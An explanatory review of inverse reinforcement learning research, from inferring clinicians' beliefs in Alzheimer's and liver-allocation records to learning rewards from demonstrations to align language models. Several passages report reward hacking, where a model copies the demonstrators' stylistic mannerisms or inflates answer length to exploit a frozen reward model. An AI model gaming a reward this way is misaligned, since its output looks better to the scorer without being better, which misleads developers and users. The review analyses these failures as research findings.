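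From 1,000 simulated histories, INTERPOLE correctly put her threshold at about 90 per cent. A competing method that first estimated the test's true error rates put it at about 70 per cent, which would make her look hasty when she actually trusts the test too much. But Hüyük and colleagues gave INTERPOLE the doctor's starting belief, because they had found that the algorithm could otherwise trade it off against her view of the test.

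Their simulation of an unbiased doctor shows why an explanation shouldn't be judged by how well it predicts decisions. INTERPOLE and one form of IRL were almost equally good at predicting when she would stop testing, with average errors of 5.38 and 5.42. Yet the IRL method's estimate of her beliefs was more than forty times further from the truth than INTERPOLE's, measured by KL divergence.

For real data, Hüyük and colleagues used the same Alzheimer's records as the study of optimism. INTERPOLE's area under the ROC curve was 0.60, so it would rank a visit with a scan above one without a scan 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Behaviour cloning scored 0.61, so INTERPOLE was almost as accurate, but neither method predicted well which visits would include a scan.

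Hüyük and colleagues used the fitted beliefs to audit the decisions. They counted a diagnosis as belated if the doctor skipped a scan that was likely under the model and a later scan made her at least 90 per cent certain. This happened to 6.5 per cent of all patients and 9.3 per cent of those over 75. They also judged that 19 per cent of scans were uninformative, because no result would have changed the doctor's beliefs much. The figure was 26 per cent for patients who had signs of impairment at their first visit. But a "belated" diagnosis may only reflect the study's scanning schedule.

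Hüyük and colleagues also showed the output to nine clinicians from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and China, without telling them which method was being tested. All nine preferred a plot of changing beliefs to a list of test results and actions. Seven preferred decision boundaries to a reward function. Several liked the triangular diagrams but could not tell how the points were computed or what the scale meant.

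The survey asked which picture best expressed a stated hypothesis, so it measured clarity, not whether the hypothesis was true. One clinician chose INTERPOLE's diagram as the clearest way to show that an MRI had revealed a patient's impairment, but called that hypothesis false. The clinician wrote that the cognitive scores had already shown the decline, and that doctors order these scans mainly to rule out other causes. The van der Schaar Lab also hopes to use such models to give clinicians feedback, but a survey with two multiple-choice questions could not test whether that feedback would improve anyone's decisions.

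### How priorities change over time

The other three models assume that a doctor decides the same way throughout the records. *Inverse Contextual Bandits* (Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2021) lets this change. In a contextual bandit problem, someone repeatedly sees the features of several options, chooses one, and learns from the result. The inverse problem is to infer from the choices alone how that person's view of what matters developed.

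Hüyük and colleagues studied the allocation of donated livers in the United States, using data from 1995 to 2020. They sampled 2,500 donated organs and compared the patient who received each one with two others on the waiting list at the time. They left out everyone who never had a transplant, so the sample seems to exclude people who died waiting.

The model scores each patient by a weighted sum of eight features, including age, blood-type mismatch and several laboratory results, and patients with higher scores are more likely to get the organ. The weights can change between consecutive decisions, and the algorithm assumes that small changes are more likely than large ones. It then samples histories of the weights that fit the choices. A feature's importance is its share of the total weight, ignoring signs, so it can fall simply because another feature's has risen.

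Hüyük and colleagues compared the results with the history of MELD, a score for the severity of liver disease calculated from creatinine, bilirubin and INR (a measure of blood clotting).

| Policy history | Inferred change |
|---|---|
| MELD introduced in 2002 | INR and creatinine, the least important features in 2000, gain importance |
| Growing use of exceptions, which give priority to patients with conditions such as liver cancer | Both lose importance towards the end of the decade |
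| Cap on exceptions in 2015 | Both gain importance again |

The algorithm had no access to these dates, so the match is the best evidence from outside the records for any of the four models. *Inverse Online Learning* (2022), a related study from the lab, looks at decisions to accept or reject liver offers and also finds that MELD was the main consideration when it was introduced. But Hüyük and colleagues note that scores such as MELD drive allocation in practice, so the method has largely recovered a published rule. That is a good check that it can detect a real change, but it reveals little about what any doctor believed.

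In simulations where a decision-maker changed abruptly halfway through, the method had an average error of 0.150, compared with 0.262 for standard Bayesian IRL. In another test, where a MELD-based policy was introduced and later withdrawn, the method performed about as well as an existing technique that detects change points, with errors of 0.308 and 0.310 respectively.

The result for bilirubin fits the policy history less well. Bilirubin has been part of MELD from the start, but its inferred importance did not rise until 2008. Hüyük and colleagues suggest that bilirubin counts for less in the score and may have mattered more once patients became sicker. That could be true, but they thought of it after seeing the curve. They themselves advise fixing the hypothesis and the relevant dates beforehand, and warn that running the method first and then looking for trends to explain is not a valid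 use of it.

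## Aligning language models by inferring rewards from examples

Van der Schaar's lab could not experiment freely in medicine, but researchers can with language models, because a model can write as many trial answers as they want.

Developers usually align a language model in stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to reproduce example answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which produces *preference data*. Developers train a reward model on these choices, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

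Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *InverseRLignment*, propose learning the reward from example answers instead of comparisons, an approach they call Alignment from Demonstrations (AfD). They argue that preference data is noisy, because both answers usually come from the same model and annotators can be very unsure which is better. They also consider it expensive, because the best results come from collecting new comparisons throughout training, and a possible threat to privacy, since a hospital may not be able to show its data to outside annotators or a commercial model.

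Sun and van der Schaar's last complaint is that turning choices into scores requires a modelling assumption. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, in which answer A beats answer B with probability 1/(1 + exp(r_B − r_A)), where r is an answer's score. An answer that scores one point higher than another should therefore win 73 per cent of the time, whatever the prompt. They object that some prompts are much harder to judge than others, and compare using one model for all prompts to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker.

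### A decision problem without a reward

AfD treats writing as a series of decisions. The state is the text so far, including the prompt. The action is the next token, and adding it to the text gives the next state. The language model is the policy. Only the reward is missing, because no rule determines how good a finished answer is.

Fine-tuning is therefore behaviour cloning and has the same weakness. The model learns to continue text that demonstrators wrote, but in use it continues its own text, so one odd token can lead it to write text unlike any of the examples. In the worst case, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the answer's length. If an expert corrects the learner as it practises continuing its own text, that growth can be linear. A language model can practise freely but has no such expert, so AfD uses a learned reward instead.

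### The two directions of KL divergence

Sun and van der Schaar's main theoretical result concerns how to measure the gap between the model and the demonstrators. Let p(y) be the probability that a demonstrator gives answer y to some prompt, and π(y) the probability that the model does. The divergence from the demonstrations to the model is

KL(p ‖ π) = Σ p(y) log p(y) − Σ p(y) log π(y).

Training can change only the second sum, so minimising the divergence means maximising the average log-probability of the demonstrated answers. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so this is exactly the objective of supervised fine-tuning.

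Swapping the two distributions gives

KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(y) [log π(y) − log p(y)].

This is harder to minimise because it requires p(y) for answers the model invents, and the researcher has only a sample of what demonstrators wrote. The usual solution is to train a *discriminator*, D, which estimates the probability that an answer is a demonstration and not the model's own. With equal numbers of each, the ideal discriminator is D(y) = p(y)/(p(y) + π(y)). It follows that

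log D(y) − log(1 − D(y)) = log p(y) − log π(y),

which is the bracket above with its sign reversed. The discriminator's output can therefore serve as the reward.

An invented prompt shows the difference. A visitor asks the way to the station, and there are two good answers: "left, then right" and "right, then left". Demonstrators give the first 60 per cent of the time and the second 38 per cent, and 1 per cent of the time each they say "left, then left" or "right, then right", which are wrong. Suppose the model is so weak that it chooses the second turn without remembering the first. These are the best policies it can reach:

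| Answer | Demonstrators | Minimising KL(p ‖ π) | Minimising KL(π ‖ p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, then right | 60% | 37% | 96% |
| Right, then left | 38% | 15% | Under 0.1% |
| Either wrong answer | 2% | 48% | 4% |

Fine-tuning spreads the model's probability across all the demonstrators' answers, which researchers call *mass-covering*, and nearly half of the model's answers combine two good routes into a bad one. Under the opposite objective, called *mode-seeking*, the model settles on the most typical answer and almost never gives the alternative. A model able to match the demonstrators exactly would do so under either objective, so the choice matters only when the model can't match them.

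The discriminator also has to change as the model does. For the fine-tuned model in the table, the ideal reward is 0.48 for the common route, 0.92 for the rarer one and −3.17 for each wrong answer. The rarer route scores highest because the model doesn't give it often enough. If the reward stayed fixed, a model trained hard to maximize it would always recommend that route, so researchers normally alternate between retraining the discriminator and the model. Sun and van der Schaar consider this too unstable and computationally demanding for language models, and look for a reward they can train once.

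### Which answers to compare

The obvious way to train that reward, with demonstrations as positive examples and the initial model's answers as negative ones, can lead to *reward hacking*. The demonstrations come from people or a stronger model, and they differ from the initial model's answers in many ways unrelated to quality, such as favourite verbs or formatting. The discriminator can separate the two groups by these differences alone. A language model trained on the resulting reward will copy mannerisms and may get worse.

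Sun and van der Schaar instead fine-tune the model on the demonstrations first, then train the discriminator to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the initial model's. Because the fine-tuned model starts from the initial one, their answers should differ less in irrelevant ways. The researchers use the reward mainly for *best-of-N*, where the fine-tuned model writes N answers and the reward model picks one.

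This changes the ideal reward to log π_SFT(y) − log π₀(y), where π_SFT is the fine-tuned model and π₀ the initial one. The demonstrators no longer appear in it. This reward is higher for outputs that fine-tuning made more likely, so using it assumes that moving the model further in the same direction is an improvement.

In the station example, suppose the initial model chose each turn at random. The reward is then 0.40 for the common route, −0.05 for a wrong answer and −0.50 for the rarer route. With ten candidates, best-of-N gives the common route 99 per cent of the time, so the shortcut produces a mode-seeking result. The reward also ranks the rarer route, which is a good answer, below a wrong one.

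### The Harmless and Helpful experiments

Sun and van der Schaar tested AfD on the Harmless and Helpful prompts from a public Anthropic dataset, using demonstrations written by GPT-4. They trained GPT-2 for the Harmless prompts and the two-billion-parameter Gemma, the largest model their hardware allowed, for the Helpful ones. They scored answers with public reward models, which they treated as the true standard, and also had GPT-4 compare answers in pairs.

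With fine-tuning alone, GPT-2 scored 1.79 on Harmless, above the 1.70 of GPT-4's demonstrations. GPT-2 is not a better assistant than GPT-4, so this score must measure something much narrower than alignment. GPT-4 also declined to answer some test prompts. On Helpful, where good answers vary more, fine-tuning did not reach the demonstrator's level.

The comparison of reward models on Harmless is the clearest evidence for the choice of training pairs. The win rate is measured against a single answer that the model generated without random sampling.

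| What the reward model compares | Score, best of 2 | Score, best of 50 | Win rate, best of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned and initial answers | 1.90 | 2.33 | 80.5% |
| Demonstrations and initial answers | 1.69 | 1.33 | 19.3% |
| Demonstrations and fine-tuned answers | 1.66 | 1.31 | 16.7% |
| Human preference pairs | 1.86 | 2.06 | 73.5% |

With either naive reward, choosing from more candidates makes the answers worse, as expected if the discriminator has learned mannerisms. Sun and van der Schaar also calculated log π_SFT − log π₀ directly from the two language models, without training a discriminator, and this scored 2.38. The trained reward model therefore mainly saves memory.

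The results were more mixed when GPT-4 was the judge. On Harmless, it rated the AfD reward's choices above those of the preference-based reward in 42 per cent of cases and below them in 23 per cent. On Helpful, the preference-based reward won by 38 per cent to 32. Both beat plain fine-tuning on Helpful more than 93 per cent of the time. GPT-4 was judging models trained to imitate it, which may have favoured AfD, but the scores from the public reward models don't have this problem.

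### Are demonstrations cleaner than preferences?

Sun and van der Schaar write that demonstration data "always enjoys higher quality and less noise". Their evidence is that DPO worked better with GPT-4's demonstrations as the preferred answers and the initial model's answers as the rejected ones than it did with human preference pairs. But the human preference pairs came from an older dataset of other models' answers, so the result may only reflect the quality of GPT-4's answers, not an advantage of demonstrations over preference pairs.

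Because of GPT-4's content filter, Sun and van der Schaar obtained demonstrations for only 25,600 of the 42,500 Harmless training prompts. The missing prompts were presumably among the most dangerous, where good examples matter most. Relying on GPT-4 also gives up the promised privacy, since the prompts go to a commercial company, and it requires a strong model that someone has already aligned.

The word "always" is hard to reconcile with the possible flaws in demonstration data. A hospital that wanted to keep its data private could use its own doctors' answers, but those might contain the same mix of expertise and prejudice that van der Schaar described to MPs. Sun and van der Schaar warn in the paper's impact statement that demonstrations can carry their sources' prejudices, and they leave the effects of data quality and diversity to future work.

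Sun and van der Schaar (2025) were more cautious a year later. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, published in July 2025, they wrote that collecting ideal answers from users at scale would be prohibitively expensive and mentally demanding. People are often better at choosing between two answers than at writing one, and Sun and van der Schaar call preference data more scalable and practical.

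### What the 2025 review offers

Sun and van der Schaar also gave tutorials on the review's subject at the AAAI and ACL conferences that year. The review uses "inverse reinforcement learning" for any method that infers a reward from human data, including RLHF and DPO. The medical work used the term more narrowly, and the reward there was supposed to describe what a particular doctor wanted. AfD's reward instead describes what fine-tuning changed in a model.

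Sun and van der Schaar give three reasons for learning an explicit reward. It can be learned from whatever feedback is available, including comparisons from people who couldn't write a good answer themselves. It lets a model search for good solutions to mathematical problems instead of copying worked examples. It can also improve answers while the model is in use by filtering out weak candidates, which fine-tuning alone cannot do.

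The second reason is weaker than it looks. As they acknowledge, the strongest recent reasoning models had learned from automatic checks that the final answer was correct, which need no learned reward. They also cite studies in which even spurious rewards improved performance considerably, and infer that much of the gain comes from models learning a useful answer format.

Of the unsolved problems, they emphasise generalisation most. A reward model has to work on prompts, answers and language models unlike those it learned from, and it often fails. If developers optimise against it for too long, its scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Reward models also tend to pick up people's preference for long answers. Fresh feedback on the current model's answers would help, but it is expensive, and most public datasets contain answers from older models.

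### Later work from the lab

Van der Schaar has co-authored several other papers on learning rewards for language models, two of which address the limits of giving a whole answer a single score. *Few-shot Steerable Alignment* (Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues, 2024) deals with differences in what people want. Sun and van der Schaar describe its method as inferring hidden variables for each user and making the reward depend on them. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) divides the score among the answer's tokens according to the reward model's attention weights, which indicate how much each token influenced the score. This makes reinforcement learning more stable and efficient.

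*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) points out that AfD avoids training the model and the discriminator together and doesn't deal with difficult reasoning. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) addresses both limitations. Its method learns a reward for reasoning steps from worked solutions, and alternates between updating this reward and updating the language model.

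They also choose their training pairs differently. The positive examples are expert solutions plus any of the model's own solutions that reach the expert's final answer. The negative examples are the model's other solutions plus expert solutions that they have inserted errors into. Since both groups contain expert and model writing, the discriminator can't rely on style.

Fanconi and colleagues tested three language models on three sets of questions: school mathematics, medicine and a broad mix of subjects. Their method beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations. The largest gain they highlight is in mathematics, where one model went from 70.1 to 85.8 per cent correct. On the mixed questions, another model scored 47.2 per cent with fine-tuning and 43.3 per cent with their method.

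The count of seven wins is generous, because Fanconi and colleagues took the best of three versions of the method in each combination. The versions score the reasoning at every token, at intervals or only at the end. At least one win, 69.2 to 67.4 in medicine, is also within the margin of error. Scoring only at the end was best in seven combinations, even though the method is meant to reward individual steps. The detailed reward may be more useful for diagnosis, since it located the faulty step in a solution with up to 86.1 per cent accuracy.

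The method also gets more help than the phrase "no external verifier" suggests, because it sorts the model's solutions by whether they match the expert's final answer, which serves as an answer key. A comparison with fine-tuning can't show how much of the gain comes from this key and how much from the inferred reward.

### Tests by other groups

*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* provides the most direct outside comparison. It adapts AVRIL, the lab's Bayesian method for medical records, into AVA, which learns a reward for every token together with the policy. On general instructions, AVA's answers won 58.1 per cent of comparisons with plain fine-tuning and lost 34.7 per cent. Against a model trained by DPO on AfD's pairs, they won 57.2 per cent and lost 35.9 per cent. On mathematics, AVA had a smaller lead over fine-tuning,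 winning 47.0 per cent and losing 43.3 per cent, and it tied with AfD at 44.3 per cent each.

AVA also produced a result that, if it holds, would strongly support learning from demonstrations. A reward model trained only on the answers people had chosen predicted their preferences on Harmless with 70.5 per cent accuracy, against 70.0 per cent for a Bradley–Terry model trained on both chosen and rejected answers. But five of the first model's six published accuracy figures are identical to those of a variant also trained on the rejected answers. That looks like an error in the table, so the result needs repeating.

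Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment*, focus on safety. They have the language model write its own refusals in seven categories of harmful request, and train a separate reward model on each category so that common dangers don't crowd out rare ones. During reinforcement learning, they adjust each reward by how far the model's answer is from the demonstration and how clearly the reward model separates the two. They report beating every baseline on safety while keeping the model useful. They explain the weighting inconsistently, describing the examples that get more weight as easier in one passage and as the most challenging in another. They also learn rewards with a method from a different group, so their success supports the general approach more than AfD's specific method.

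*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, July 2026) is the fullest test of when an inferred reward adds anything to fine-tuning. It introduces PARED, which compares demonstrations directly with the current model's answers. To limit reward hacking, PARED gives its discriminator only eight features of each answer, including its length, its topics, and another model's ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness. Despite the title, the demonstrations came from language models, GPT-5.1 in the main experiments and DeepSeek-V3.2 in one other. A Gemini model judged the answers. The table gives each model's win rate against itself before the extra training, excluding ties.

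| Training | Qwen, 4,000 examples | Qwen, 500 examples | Gemma, 4,000 examples | Qwen, other prompts, 4,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning alone | 79.0% | 57.9% | 50.1% | 56.1% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% | 64.6% | 51.7% | 71.7% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% | 65.5% | 61.8% | 66.6% |

PARED after fine-tuning beat fine-tuning alone in all four settings, so the examples contained something that fine-tuning had missed. On its own, PARED did worse than fine-tuning in the first setting, where examples were plentiful. In that setting, DPO after fine-tuning reached 82.0 per cent against PARED's 85.8, with overlapping confidence intervals. With Gemma, using the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings as the reward after fine-tuning reached 75.9 per cent, well above PARED's 61.8, without inferring any reward from the demonstrations.

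Wiliński and colleagues also tested training the discriminator once and then freezing it, as in AfD. In the first setting, the frozen reward favoured length, and the fine-tuned model exploited this by lengthening its answers from an average of 574 tokens to 1,480. Its win rate fell from 79.0 per cent before PARED to 58.1 per cent. Retraining the discriminator as the model changed kept answers near 648 tokens and produced the 85.8 per cent win rate in the table. With length removed from the features, the frozen version reached 83.7 per cent.
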